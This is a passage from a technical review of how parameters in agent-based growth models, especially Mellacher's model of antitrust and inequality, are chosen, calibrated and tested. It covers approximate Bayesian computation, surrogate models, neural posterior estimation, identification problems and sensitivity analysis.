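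The copying equation uses the gap in productivity, so a lag in months also has to be converted. If the leader's productivity is 1 and grows by 0.54% a quarter, a follower four months behind has a gap of about 0.7%. With 1,000 workers, that follower has a 76% chance of copying the leader each quarter. If AI made the leader improve ten times as fast, the same four-month lag would be a gap of nearly 7%, and the chance would fall to 23%.

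## Where the parameter values come from

All of these calculations start from Mellacher's published parameter values, most of which are assumptions. Of the 22 values listed in the 2023 paper, one comes directly from data and 17 are Mellacher's own choices. He fitted the other four by searching for the values that brought the simulation closest to a few observed figures.

| Parameter | Value | Origin |
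|---|---|---|
| Growth of the workforce, per quarter | 0.0044 | Data |
| R&D propensity | 0.02 | Chosen |
| Invention capability | 0.3 | Chosen, same as K+S |
| Imitation capability | 0.3 | Chosen, same as K+S |
| Imitation capability of entrepreneurs | 3 | Chosen |
| Share of researchers who look for inventions | 0.5 | Chosen, same as K+S |
| Mean of the invention draw | 0 | Chosen |
| Chance of success when founding an industry | 0.01 | Chosen |
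| Entrepreneurs' savings rate | 0.2 | Chosen |
| Chance that the grid of industries grows, per side and quarter (two values) | 0.008 | Chosen |
| Parameter for the chance of an antitrust split | 0.8 | Chosen |
| Workers at the start | 10,000 | Chosen |
| Entrepreneurs at the start | 100 | Chosen |
| Grid at the start (two values) | 2 by 2 | Chosen |
| Industries in use at the start | 1 | Chosen |
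| Productivity at the start | 1 | Chosen |
| Sigma | 0.0115 | Fitted |
| Imitation distance penalty | 150.4 | Fitted |
| Target profit rate | 0.332 | Fitted |
| Maximum market share under antitrust | 0.150 | Fitted |

### Data, convenience and inheritance

Mellacher set the growth of the workforce to the average growth of the US population from 1820 to 2018, taken from the Maddison Project Database, a collection of historical estimates of population and output. He labels the figure annualised in his table, but the simulation applies it every quarter, which gives 1.8% a year. That rate is reasonable for the two centuries as a whole, but the real population grew by only about 1% a year between 1980 and 2018, the decades the paper sets out to explain. The simulated firms therefore gain researchers too quickly in those decades, which matters because the chance of inventing depends on headcount.

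Mellacher says he limited the number of entrepreneurs and industries because more would slow the program down. He cites no estimate for the research parameters. Both capabilities and the even split of researchers match the 2010 K+S model, where Dosi and colleagues list them without a source. The evidence behind the fixed R&D propensity supports a constant ratio within a sector, but no particular value. Mellacher justifies the entrepreneurs' capability of 3 only by arguing that entrepreneurs may be unusually good at research, which doesn't explain why they should be ten times as good.

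These choices also affect the fitted values. With the 2021 version's propensity of 0.05, a laggard with 100 workers would invent in 51% of quarters instead of 25.5%, so it would get the same growth from inventing with half the sigma. The fitted sigma therefore applies only with a propensity of 0.02 and a capability of 0.3. Anyone who changes either value, for instance to represent AI already in use before 2018, would need to refit sigma.

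### The four targets

Each run starts with 300 quarters for the simulated economy to settle, after which the calendar begins at 1820. Mellacher ran the model 30,000 times, each time drawing the four fitted parameters from uniform distributions, so that every value within a parameter's range was equally likely. The paper does not give the ranges. He then used approximate Bayesian computation to estimate from these runs which parameter values produce output close to the data.

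The calibration targets were the average growth of output per person from 1820 to 2018 and the share of pre-tax income that went to the richest 1% of Americans in 1939, 1980 and 2018. Mellacher then ran the model 1,000 times with the fitted values. The table compares the results with the targets.

| Target | Observed | Simulated average | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year, 1820–2018 | 1.63% | 1.77% | 0.13 points |
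| Top 1% income share, 1939 | 19.6% | 21.8% | 1.7 points |
| Top 1% income share, 1980 | 10.4% | 12.9% | 4.7 points |
| Top 1% income share, 2018 | 19.3% | 19.0% | 2.7 points |

The match is good for a model this simple. The small error in growth would leave output per person about 30% too high after two centuries. Mellacher suggests that the simulated share for 1939 is too high because the model leaves out the New Deal and other policies that reduced inequality.

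The model matches the change since 1980 less closely. The top share rose 8.8 points in the data and 6.1 points in the simulation, so the model reproduces about 70% of the increase in inequality it was built to explain.

An average over two centuries also doesn't constrain when growth happens. Productivity in the baseline grows by about 2.2% a year after 1980, faster than output per person does over the whole simulation. Terranova and Turco quote US figures that show the opposite pattern, with output growth falling from 3.7% a year between 1947 and 1980 to 2.7% between 1980 and 2017. These growth measures differ, but including a growth rate for each period in the fit would probably have produced different values of sigma and the distance penalty.

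Anyone repeating the fit should also check how the program measures growth. The printed formula multiplies productivity growth by the growth of total employment, which would give growth in total output. But the simulated 1.77% can only be growth per person, because the workforce alone grows by 1.8% a year.

### Profits standing in for top incomes

Mellacher compares the top 1% in the data with the model's entrepreneurs, who stand in for the richest 1% and start out as about 1% of the population. Entrepreneurs receive all the profits and no wages, and workers receive only wages. Fitting the top income share therefore means fitting the profit share, and a share of 19% for entrepreneurs in 2018 implies a labour share of about 81%.

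That is much higher than the 70.9% in the US data that Delli Gatti and colleagues used. In reality, many people in the top 1% earn large salaries, and some profits go to people outside it, for instance through pension funds. The model has no machines, so profits are its only income from capital. An economist who wants to know what AI does to the labour share could add the observed labour share as a target, but the model probably couldn't then produce high profits without making top incomes too high, because it treats profits and top incomes as the same thing.

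The comparison also becomes less exact over time. Workers never become entrepreneurs, so the number of entrepreneurs can grow only when the owner of several firms dies and two heirs divide them. This happens too rarely for the number of entrepreneurs to grow faster than the workforce. By 2018 they are probably well under 1% of the population.

### No target for concentration

None of the four targets measures market concentration (with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, for example), the number of firms, the rate of entry or the gap between leaders and laggards, so the fit does nothing to make the simulated level of concentration realistic. Mellacher checked afterwards whether concentration and the other nine facts about declining dynamism moved in the right direction.

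The direction of concentration after 1980 depends heavily on the timeline Mellacher imposed. He relied on historians' accounts of a golden age of American antitrust from the 1940s to the 1970s, followed by the influence of the Chicago school, whose scholars argued that market power alone did not justify breaking up a firm. He represented this history with the antitrust rule that ends in 1980. After that, concentration can rise in every industry where the limit would have held a firm back.

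Two of the fitted parameters make it easy to match the income targets around this switch. If every firm were at the 15% market-share limit, profits would be 13.3% of sales, close to the simulated 12.9% in 1980. Without the limit, the target profit rate allows profits of up to 24.9% of sales. Mellacher could therefore match the low inequality of 1980 by adjusting the limit, and the higher levels in 1939 and 2018 by adjusting the target profit rate. So the good fit is weak evidence that the end of strict antitrust caused the rise in inequality, although it shows that this explanation is consistent with the four numbers.

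Mellacher admits that a limit of 15% seems very low. He defends it by citing a 1960s merger that American courts blocked even though the combined firm would have had only 5% of the market. But the model's government breaks up firms that have grown on their own, which American authorities have rarely done.

Mellacher also makes a small dating error. He labels the end of the simulation 2018, but it comes 168 quarters after the beginning of 1980, which would be 2022. This may be why entrepreneurs' share of income is 19.0% in the comparison for 2018 and 19.5% in the final quarter.

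### How other modellers choose their values

Dosi and colleagues set the values of the 2010 K+S model by hand and say that models of this kind involve little calibration overall. Instead, they check that firms' rules resemble how researchers have seen real firms behave, and that the simulated economy reproduces many regularities in real data, such as the skewed distribution of firm sizes and the large swings of investment over the business cycle. They also look for policy conclusions that hold when they change the parameters within reason.

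This approach supports the rules better than the numbers in them. For example, surveys show that European firms mostly set prices by adding a markup to their costs, so the model's machine makers do the same, but their markup of 4% has no source. The maximum rate at which a firm's stock of machines can grow is one of the few limits based on outside measurements.

The multi-sector K+S model of 2021 keeps the R&D propensity of 4% and the range of productivity draws. But Dosi and colleagues cut the two search capabilities from 0.3 to 0.1 and raised the payback period, the time in which a new machine has to pay for itself, from three periods to nine. They explain neither change in their parameter table. A longer payback period makes firms replace old machines sooner, so new technology spreads faster through the economy, much as it would if copying were easier.

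Dawid and Neugart use more outside evidence, though all of it concerns the labour market and profits, because firms in their model do no research. For example, studies found that people who had lost their jobs earned between 4% and 25% less in their new ones. Dawid and Neugart chose how quickly unemployed workers lower the wage they will accept so that a worker would earn about 10% less after four quarters out of work. They adjusted the speed of entry so that new firms would compete away the industry's profits in about ten years, but they cite no study for that figure.

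Terranova and Turco base household spending rates on a study of American savings. Workers in their model spend 90% of their income and firm owners 60%, compared with 91% for the middle fifth of households in the study and 62.8% for the richest 5%. They set most other parameters by what they call output validation, which means looking for a baseline that reproduces a wide range of regularities.

Across these models, the values for jobs, wages and spending are the best supported. The research parameters, which drive growth and much of the market concentration, have the least evidence behind them.

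### Comparing the research parameters with real firms

The R&D propensity is the easiest of these parameters to compare with data. In Mellacher's model, researchers' pay is about 2% of the wage bill, or about 1.6% of national income in 2018. American businesses have spent more than 2% of national output on research in recent years, so the assumption is somewhat low but of the right order of magnitude.

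However, Mellacher's model gives every industry the same propensity, and a single national figure suits few real industries. For a software industry, 10% might be more realistic than 2%. At 10%, a laggard with 100 workers would invent in 74% of quarters instead of 25.5%, and firms would reach the ceiling of one invention a quarter at a much smaller size. Size would then matter less, so a study of AI companies that kept the 2% might exaggerate the advantage of large firms.

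Sigma is harder to measure because nobody observes the draws. Firms discard techniques that would make them less productive, and their measured productivity also changes when they copy rivals, gain customers or misreport their output. In Mellacher's model, the annual productivity growth of a 100-worker laggard has a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points due to luck in its own inventing. Real firms' measured productivity typically varies far more from year to year. Raising sigma to match would make the simulated economy grow much too fast, because sigma also sets the average gain. Matching both growth and variation would require a separate source of randomness that does not add to growth.

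The shape of the distribution is also uncertain. Dosi and colleagues cite studies in which extreme rises and falls in firms' growth rates are much more common than under a normal distribution. These findings don't necessarily count against Mellacher's normal draws, because competition and investment can turn modest productivity draws into large changes in firm size. The K+S simulation also produces extreme growth rates, although none of its productivity draws exceeds 15%.

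Productivity differences between firms depend on both sigma and copying, so they can't be used alone to estimate either one. In the multi-sector model of Dosi and colleagues, the standard deviation of productivity in the consumer-goods sector averages 26%, but another model could produce the same spread with smaller draws and slower copying.

The speed of copying is the hardest value to determine. With the published values, a firm 5% behind a leader whose productivity is 1 takes about 7 years on average to copy the leader if it has 100 workers, and about 10 months if it has 1,000.

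Suppose a survey found that firms take 18 months on average to copy a rival's technique. If the typical surveyed firm corresponded to a simulated firm with 100 workers, the imitation capability would have to be about 1.6. If it corresponded to one with 1,000 workers, the capability would have to be about 0.16. Mellacher's value of 0.3 lies between the two, so whether the survey supported it would depend on how the economist matched real firms to simulated ones.

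A firm's skills and organisation also matter. Terranova and Turco cite studies of the spread of computers which found that firms gained from new information technology when they already had suitable skills and organisation, and that some firms without them lost out. Two firms of the same size, equally far behind the leader, could therefore copy at very different speeds, but Mellacher's equation gives them the same chance of copying.

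### Why a capability cannot move between models

When a modeller adds research to an existing simulation, a capability value copied from another paper may not have the same meaning. For example, 0.3 appears in both the 2010 K+S model and Mellacher's, but it measures different things in each.

| Model | Firm's research effort | What the capability multiplies | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellacher | 2% of production staff | Number of researchers | 0.3 |
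| Dosi and colleagues, 2010 K+S | 4% of previous sales | Research spending | 0.3 |
| Dosi and colleagues, multi-sector K+S | 4% of previous sales | A normalised share of research workers | 0.1 |
| Terranova and Turco | A fixed share of net profits | Research spending | One value for inventing and copying |

Under the 2010 equation as printed, a machine maker with sales of 50 spends 2 on research and puts half of that into invention, which gives it a 26% chance of success. If the modeller restated every price and wage in a currency worth half as much, the chance would rise to 45%, although nothing real had changed. The equation multiplies the capability parameter by an amount of money, so the parameter's value is tied to the price level.

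The capability parameter is lower in the multi-sector model, at 0.1, than in the 2010 model, but it is used with a normalised share on a different scale, so the difference is little evidence that invention is harder. If the normalised share were an ordinary fraction between 0 and 1, the chance of success could never exceed 9.5%. On average, about 26% of machine makers achieve incremental innovations in each period, so the normalised share must typically be around 3.

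Terranova and Turco's research budget depends on profits, so a firm that makes a loss does no research. A firm with net profits of 10% of its sales would have to spend 40% of those profits to match the K+S budget. Productivity draws in their model come from a folded normal distribution, which turns every loss into a gain of the same size. With a mean of zero and the same sigma before folding, the average draw is worth twice as much as in Mellacher's model, where firms discard the half of draws that are losses. Terranova and Turco then scale the gain by how advanced the firm already is, which directly favours leaders.

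The meaning of a capability also depends on the number of simulated workers. Mellacher's economy has about 1.3 million workers at the end of a run, and the United States had roughly 155 million people in work in 2018, so one simulated worker stands for about 120 real ones. A capability of 0.3 per simulated inventor therefore amounts to about one idea per real inventor every hundred years. This is absurdly low for real researchers, but only a whole firm's chance of success has to be plausible in the model.

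The problem matters in practice when someone combines models. For example, adding Mellacher's research rule to Dawid and Neugart's industry would let firms both automate tasks and invent, but firms in that industry have about five workers. With Mellacher's values, a laggard of that size would invent in 1.5% of quarters, or about once in 17 years, and research would hardly affect the industry. It would need a capability of 6 to have the same chance of inventing as Mellacher's 100-worker laggard.

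Values stated per period also need converting when models use periods of different lengths. A capability of 0.3 per quarter, for example, is equivalent to 1.2 per year. Mellacher's periods are quarters, but the period length in the 2010 K+S model is unclear. Its growth of 2.54% per period looks annual, while Dosi and colleagues isolate business cycles with the standard filter for quarterly data.

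A modeller can carry over to a new model the chance that a typical firm succeeds within a year. They can then work out which capability gives that chance with the new model's firm sizes, period length and measure of research, and refit sigma afterwards.

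## Estimating parameters by simulation

Mellacher fitted sigma, the imitation distance penalty, the target profit rate and the antitrust limit by running the model 30,000 times. Many statistical models don't need repeated runs because an economist can write down a likelihood, which is the probability that the model, with given parameter values, would produce the observed data. The natural estimate is then the values that make this probability highest.

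Small parts of Mellacher's model do have a simple likelihood. For example, a laggard with 100 workers has about a 13% chance of improving its technique through invention in any quarter. But the data are national growth and income shares, which a vast number of different histories could have produced. With 100 firms, there are about 10^30 combinations of firms that could succeed in inventing in a single quarter. A likelihood would have to add up the probabilities of all of them over more than 1,000 quarters, along with every possible copy, entry and antitrust split. Carrella (2021), in *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters*, knows of only one agent-based model for which anyone has derived a likelihood.

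Economists run an agent-based model with many parameter values and compare the output with the data. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) breaks this down into four choices: which parameter values to try, which summary statistics to compare (average growth, for example), how to combine the differences into one number, and how to pick parameter values from the results. It also distinguishes calibration, which looks for values that make the model match the data, from estimation, which looks for the correct values. A model can match the data well with the wrong values.

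### Searching for the closest match

In simulated minimum distance, the economist chooses summary statistics, a weight for each one and a range for each parameter. A search program then runs the model repeatedly and looks for the parameter values that give the smallest distance from the data. In the simplest version:

distance = sum over all statistics of weight × (simulated average − observed value)²

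The resulting set of parameter values can depend heavily on the weights. Some economists weight all statistics equally. Others give less weight to statistics that vary a lot from run to run, usually by dividing each squared error by the statistic's variance. Mellacher used a different method, but the published results can illustrate the choice of weights. The table shows how much each target would contribute to the distance between the fitted model and the data.

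| Target | Equal weights | Weights based on variance |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1820–2018 | 0.2% | 36% |
| Top 1% income share, 1939 | 45% | 55% |
| Top 1% income share, 1980 | 54% | 9% |
| Top 1% income share, 2018 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

With equal weights, errors in growth would barely affect the search, because they are fractions of a percentage point while errors in income shares can be several points.

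The method also needs a great deal of computing. Lamperti, Roventini and Sani (2017), in *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates*, give the example of a model with five parameters that takes five seconds to run. Trying every combination of ten values per parameter would take about six days, and twenty values per parameter would take six months. With a sixth parameter, also with twenty values, it would take more than ten years. A search program tries far fewer combinations, but it can get stuck at values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

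Some parameters are hard to estimate however long the search runs. *Time is limited on the road to asymptopia* (2022), a study of models of asset prices, found that parameters that barely affect the chosen statistics were the hardest to estimate. Carrella lists two conditions that guarantee correct estimates if data and computing time are unlimited. The first is that no two sets of parameter values produce the same output, and the second is that every statistic settles to a stable value if the simulation runs for long enough. Many agent-based models probably violate both.

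An economist can estimate parameters without defining a distance between simulated and real data. Carrella, Bailey and Madsen (2020), in *Calibrating Agent-Based Models with Linear Regressions*, run the model with many random parameter values and regress each parameter on the simulated summary statistics. They then put the real statistics into the regression to estimate the parameter.

### Keeping the runs that come close

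Approximate Bayesian computation produces a range of plausible values instead of a single set. Dignum, Choudhary and Lees (2025), in *Simulation-based inference in agent-based models using spatio-temporal summary statistics*, describe its basic form:

1. Draw parameter values at random from a prior, which is a distribution that expresses how plausible the economist finds each value before seeing the data.
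2. Run the model with these values and record the summary statistics.
3. Keep the values if the statistics are within a chosen distance of the real ones.
4. Repeat until there are enough values.

The values that remain approximate the posterior, the distribution that shows how plausible each value is after seeing the data.

The approximation can be crude. A common rule is to keep the closest 10% of runs, which would be 3,000 of Mellacher's 30,000. If all four parameters mattered equally, those runs would still cover about 56% of each parameter's range, because 0.56⁴ is about 0.1. Narrowing every parameter to a tenth of its range would leave only the three closest runs.

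Mellacher therefore used a refined version developed by Blum and François. It gives more weight to the closest runs, trains a small neural network on them to predict the parameters from the statistics, and uses these predictions to correct the retained values. Mellacher chose it from eight algorithms because, on average, it best recovered known parameter values from simulated data.

Even the refined version depends on which statistics the economist compares and how many runs count as close. Its estimates also apply to only one set of data, so the economist has to repeat the comparison to fit the model to a different country.

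### A fast substitute for the model

Lamperti and colleagues reduce the number of runs by training a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts what the simulation would do. The economist supplies a range for each parameter, a test that the output should pass and a maximum number of runs. The program runs the model for a small initial set of parameter combinations, at least one of which has to pass. It trains the surrogate on the results, predicts which untried combinations will pass, runs the model for some of those and retrains the surrogate. It keeps predicting, running and retraining until it reaches the maximum number of runs. The surrogate consists of boosted decision trees. Each tree is a set of simple yes-or-no rules, and each new tree is trained with more emphasis on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong.

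One of their test cases is close to a Schumpeterian growth model. In the Island model of Fagiolo and Dosi, islands represent technologies, and each of 50 firms can produce on its island, explore for new ones or move to a better island that others have found. The surrogate had to find parameter combinations for which output grew by more than 2% per period and extreme growth rates were common. After 2,500 runs, it found about 80% of the combinations that met both conditions, and it was 3,750 times faster than the model.

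It found 90% when Lamperti and colleagues trained it on a measure of how common extreme growth rates were, rather than on pass or fail. But this version left out the growth condition and, as printed, counted a combination as a pass when extreme growth rates were rare, the opposite of the original test. The two figures therefore don't show which kind of training works better.

Lamperti and colleagues also used the same random seed for every run in these tests. Mellacher's results vary widely between runs with identical parameters, so a surrogate trained on one seed would partly be predicting the effects of that seed. A further test on the Island model averaged 100 runs for each of 500 combinations, which is more reliable but takes 50,000 runs. About 95% of the combinations the surrogate predicted would pass did so.

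A surrogate can find parameter combinations that pass the economist's test, but it can't identify which of them is correct. Lamperti and colleagues advise checking the combinations it finds with the original model.

### Networks that work backwards from the data

In *Black-box Bayesian inference for agent-based models*, Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of training neural networks to estimate a model's parameters directly from its output.

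In neural posterior estimation, the economist draws sets of parameter values from the prior, runs the model for each set and trains a neural network on the pairs of parameters and output. Given any output, the trained network returns a probability distribution over the parameters. The economist then enters the real data to get the posterior.

Neural ratio estimation trains a network to estimate the probability that a given output came from a given set of parameters. Half of the training examples pair an output with the parameters that produced it, and the other half pair it with parameters from a different run. If the network estimates an 80% probability that the real data match some parameter values, the ratio of the probability of a match to that of a mismatch is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so those values are four times as plausible as they were before the economist saw the data. Multiplying the ratio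 by the prior gives the posterior.

Both methods use every run, and the same trained network can analyse new data without further simulation. They also accept whole time series, so an economist could give the network the path of American growth since 1820 instead of a single average. This would help to determine the timing of growth as well as its overall rate.

Dyer and colleagues compared the methods on a model of traders who switch between forecasting rules, for which they could calculate the posterior almost exactly. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from that posterior, so lower numbers are better.

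| Method | Runs | Distance from the true posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Bayesian computation, three versions | 100,000 to 150,000 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| Neural posterior estimation, statistics chosen by hand | 10,000 | 0.34 |
| Neural posterior estimation, statistics chosen by the network | 10,000 | 0.48 |
| Neural ratio estimation, statistics chosen by hand | 10,000 | 0.30 |
| Neural ratio estimation, statistics chosen by the network | 10,000 | 0.24 |

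The neural methods did better with at most a tenth of the runs. However, the trader model has four types of trader and no individual agents, so Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona don't count it as agent-based. An economy with thousands of firms and workers is a harder test.

Dignum and colleagues compared the methods on Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which households move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. With 500 to 2,000 runs, both neural methods generally beat approximate Bayesian computation. Adding summary statistics sometimes made the estimates worse, because the new ones mostly repeated information the network already had.

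Researchers are now trying to extend these methods. *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026) applies the software of Dyer and colleagues to a simulated labour market. *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (2026) trains an extra network to generate additional training data, so the model itself has to be run fewer times. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that a single network trained for all possible data may work well on average but still be inaccurate for the real data being studied.

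The neural methods also require someone to design the network, which may be as difficult as choosing good statistics by hand. Dyer and colleagues assume that the simulation describes reality accurately, and they say that researchers don't yet know how well the methods work when it doesn't.

### No method wins everywhere

Carrella compared nine algorithms on 41 simulation models, 21 of them open-source agent-based models. The test runs each model many times with known parameter values, sets some runs aside, trains the algorithm on the others and uses it to estimate the parameter values of the runs set aside. Cross-validation repeats this until every run has been set aside once. A score of 1 means the algorithm recovered the values perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than always guessing the average value.

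| Algorithm | Parameters for which it was best, out of 226 | Median score | Parameters with badly overconfident ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 77 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Generalised additive model (a flexible regression) | 69 | 0.52 | 6 |
| Approximate Bayesian computation with a neural network | 33 | 0.50 | 85 |
| Linear regression | 11 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Basic approximate Bayesian computation | 2 | 0.24 | 2 |

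The last column counts the parameters for which the algorithm's 95% ranges contained the true value less than 80% of the time.

In Carrella's tests, no algorithm was best for most of the models, and each one failed on at least one parameter that another could estimate. Switching from the worst algorithm to the best raised the score by 0.32 on average, while quadrupling the number of runs raised it by only 0.04. Mellacher was therefore right to compare several algorithms. But the winner of Mellacher's comparison, approximate Bayesian computation with a neural network, was the most overconfident in Carrella's tests. Mellacher's parameter table gives single values without ranges, and any ranges from this algorithm would need checking.

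The nine algorithms did not include neural posterior or ratio estimation, and Dyer and colleagues did not test theirs against random forests. The two comparisons therefore don't show which of these methods an economist should prefer.

Even a good method may recover only some of a model's parameters. Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, used a Bayesian method to try to recover 19 parameters of a housing-market model. Eleven estimates were off by at most 15% of the parameter's range, but five were off by more than 35%, a larger error than guessing the middle of the range would give on average.

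### What growth data cannot separate

Some parameters cannot be recovered because different values produce the same data, which economists call a failure of identification. Carrella found that 10 of the 21 agent-based models had at least one parameter that no algorithm could recover. In a macroeconomic model with eight parameters, the algorithms failed completely on three and did poorly on three more.

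Mellacher's equations show how this can happen. A laggard's chance of inventing in a quarter is:

1 − exp(−capability × ½ × workers × propensity ÷ (1 + propensity))

When the number in the exponent is small, as it is for small firms, this is almost equal to capability × ½ × workers × propensity. Each invention attempt that succeeds is worth 0.4 × sigma on average, so:

expected gain per quarter ≈ 0.2 × workers × propensity × capability × sigma

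For a firm with 10 workers, the approximation gives 0.0138%, compared with an exact value of 0.0133%. Growth in small firms therefore depends on the product of the three parameters, which stays the same if one is doubled and another halved. The table gives the exact expected gains.

| Propensity | Invention capability | Sigma | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.0115 | 0.013% | 0.12% | 0.43% |
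| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.0115 | 0.013% | 0.12% | 0.43% |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.013% | 0.13% | 0.71% |

Halving the propensity and doubling the capability makes almost no difference to how often a firm of any size invents, because the exponent depends on their product. The 100-worker firm invents in 25.5% of quarters in one case and 25.7% in the other. To keep the rest of the economy the same, the economist would also have to double the imitation capability, since the firm would have half as many people copying. Output would be about 1% higher because more staff would work in production, but it would grow at the same rate.

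Halving the capability and doubling sigma leaves small firms' growth unchanged, because their improvements are rarer but larger. Large firms grow faster than before, because they are close to the limit of one invention a quarter, so halving the capability reduces their inventions by less than half. Data on growth by firm size could therefore help to separate sigma from the other two parameters.

If growth sped up among small firms that adopted AI, growth data could not show whether AI had made inventions more frequent or larger. The difference matters because, in Mellacher's equations, more frequent inventions help large followers to catch up, while larger ones favour leaders.

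Other data could separate the parameters. Research spending is the most useful, because it measures the propensity directly, which leaves only capability and sigma to separate.

The spread of productivity among firms can help an economist estimate sigma. In the table's last row, the quarterly gain of the 10-worker firm has a standard deviation of 0.20%, compared with 0.14% in the first row, although the average gain is the same. Copying also affects the spread, as in the models of *Innovation and imitation* (2020), so the economist would first need to know how quickly laggards catch up.

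Patents could show how often research succeeds, and citations could show which inventions matter and which firms build on them. But firms don't patent everything, and the model would need an extra equation to link citations to percentage gains in productivity.

### Four parameters and four targets

Mellacher fitted four parameters to four target numbers. Four parameters can usually match four targets if each parameter affects the targets in its own way, so a close match is little evidence that the model is right. With seven targets, an economist could test whether the remaining errors were larger than chance would produce.

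The four targets may also provide fewer than four independent pieces of information, because the top income shares for 1939 and 2018 mostly measure the same thing, inequality without the antitrust rule. An economist could check whether the targets determine the distance penalty by fixing it at half its fitted value and refitting the other three parameters. If the match hardly changed, the fitted value would be largely arbitrary.

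The match is not exact, even though there are as many parameters as targets. Either no combination of values can reproduce all four targets, or the algorithm failed to find one that can. Mellacher says more computation might improve the fit.

In *The Perils of Tweaking*, the philosophers Brian Epstein and Patrick Forber argue that adjusting a simulation's parameters to fit aggregate data can work, but the simulation may fit the past too closely and predict badly. The adjusted values may also stop describing what individual firms or people do, which was the reason for simulating them. Sigma could have this second problem if its fitted value made up for a wrong R&D propensity.

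### Recovering known values is not enough

Cross-validation can show that an algorithm can recover a parameter from the model's output, but not that the model is right, because the model produced all the test data. Carrella describes such tests as resting on the fiction that real parameters exist and that the model generated the data we observe.

Mellacher suggests that the New Deal reduced inequality in 1939. If so, an algorithm that perfectly recovered the parameters of every simulated economy would still misestimate those of the real one, because none of the simulations included a New Deal. It would have to attribute the lower inequality to one of the model's parameters, for instance by estimating a lower target profit rate. Cross-validation would not detect this error.

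Dyer and colleagues recommend checking the fitted model against real data by drawing parameter values from the posterior, running the model with them and seeing whether the real data would be typical of the results. This can reveal that a model can't reproduce the data at all, but it is a weak test if the economist compares only the few numbers the model was fitted to match.

Carrella recommends testing for identification even when nobody intends to estimate the model. If the data can't determine a parameter's value, the economist has to check how the results change over a wide range of values.

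## Which conclusions survive a change of assumptions

The data leave many parameters of these models undetermined, so economists have to test how much the results depend on them. Results can also depend on the random seed, the rules that firms follow and the starting state of the simulated economy. Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, warn that a regularity may appear with one set of inputs and vanish with another, and they want modellers to check for this before using a model to judge policies.

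### Repeated runs

When only the seed changes, runs differ by chance alone. Modellers average many runs and work out how precisely they know the average:

standard error = standard deviation across runs ÷ √(number of runs)

The number of runs limits which effects a modeller can detect. In Mellacher's baseline, the final number of industries has a standard deviation of 43, so the standard error of the average is 1.4 with the 1,000 runs he made and would be 8.6 with 25. When he made technological opportunities grow faster, the average number of industries rose from 112 to 120. With 1,000 runs of each version, that difference is four times its standard error, so chance almost certainly didn't cause it. With 25 runs of each, it would have been less than one standard error and impossible to tell from noise.

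Terranova and Turco ran each version of their model 25 times. When machine makers can't copy one another, the average markup rises from 6% to 181%. The 25 runs are enough to show that markups rise, but too few to measure the increase precisely. The standard deviation across runs is about 149 percentage points, so the average markup without copying could plausibly be anywhere from 120% to 240% over a very large number of runs.

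With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the size of an effect matters too. Significance labels also need checking. Mellacher marks a fall in quarterly growth from 0.544% to 0.539% as highly significant, but the reported averages and standard deviations imply a difference of only 1.4 standard errors. The label looks like a mistake, though a fall this small wouldn't matter even if it were significant.

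### Why one-at-a-time tests mislead

The simplest way to test a parameter is to change it, keep everything else the same and run the model again. Mellacher's invention equation shows what can go wrong. Suppose an economist raises the R&D propensity by 1%, from 0.02 to 0.0202, and asks by what percentage a laggard's expected gain from inventing rises. Economists call this ratio an elasticity. If x is 0.3 times the number of inventors, then:

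elasticity = x ÷ (exp(x) − 1) ÷ (1 + propensity)

Raising the propensity by 1% raises the gain by 0.84% in a firm with 100 workers, which has 0.98 inventors and an x of 0.29. A firm with 1,020 workers has 1,000 in production and 20 in research, 10 of whom look for inventions. Its x is 3, and the gain rises by only 0.15% because the firm already invents in 95% of quarters. Raising sigma by 1% raises the gain by 1% in both firms. A test run while simulated firms are small would therefore suggest that the propensity matters almost as much as sigma, while the same test in a mature economy with large firms would suggest that it hardly matters.

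Parameters also interact. In the firm with 1,020 workers, halving either the propensity or the invention capability cuts the expected gain by 18%. Halving both cuts it by 44%, more than the 36% sum of the separate effects, because each change moves the firm further from the ceiling of one invention a quarter and so increases the effect of the other.

One-at-a-time tests also cover very little of the parameter space. With two parameters, all the combinations can be drawn as a square with the baseline at its centre. The tests can only reach points inside the largest circle that fits in the square, which covers 79% of it. The equivalent ball fills 0.25% of the space with ten parameters and about two billionths with the 22 values in Mellacher's table.

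### Screening with elementary effects

Morris screening, which dates from 1991, still changes one parameter at a time but does so from many starting points:

1. Rescale every parameter so that its range runs from 0 to 1.
2. Pick a random combination of values and run the model.
3. Change one parameter by a set step and run the model again. Divide the change in the result by the size of the step. This is the elementary effect.
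4. Keep that change, move on to the next parameter, and continue until each has changed once.
5. Start again from other random combinations, and average the absolute size of each parameter's effects.

The absolute size matters because the effects of a parameter that raises unemployment in some economies and lowers it in others could otherwise average out to zero. A parameter whose effect varies a lot across economies, as the R&D propensity's does with firm size, interacts with other parameters or acts non-linearly.

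One path through k parameters takes k + 1 model runs. That is few enough that the method is practical for separating the parameters that matter from those that don't, but the average effect doesn't measure the share of the variation each parameter causes.

### Dividing up the variance

Sobol indices measure those shares. Let every parameter vary over its range, and call the result Y. The index for the effect of parameter X on its own is:

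direct index = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average result when X has a particular value and everything else varies. If that average changes a lot with X, the index is close to 1. The total index adds all of X's interactions with other parameters:

total index = 1 − Var(E[Y | all parameters except X]) ÷ Var(Y)

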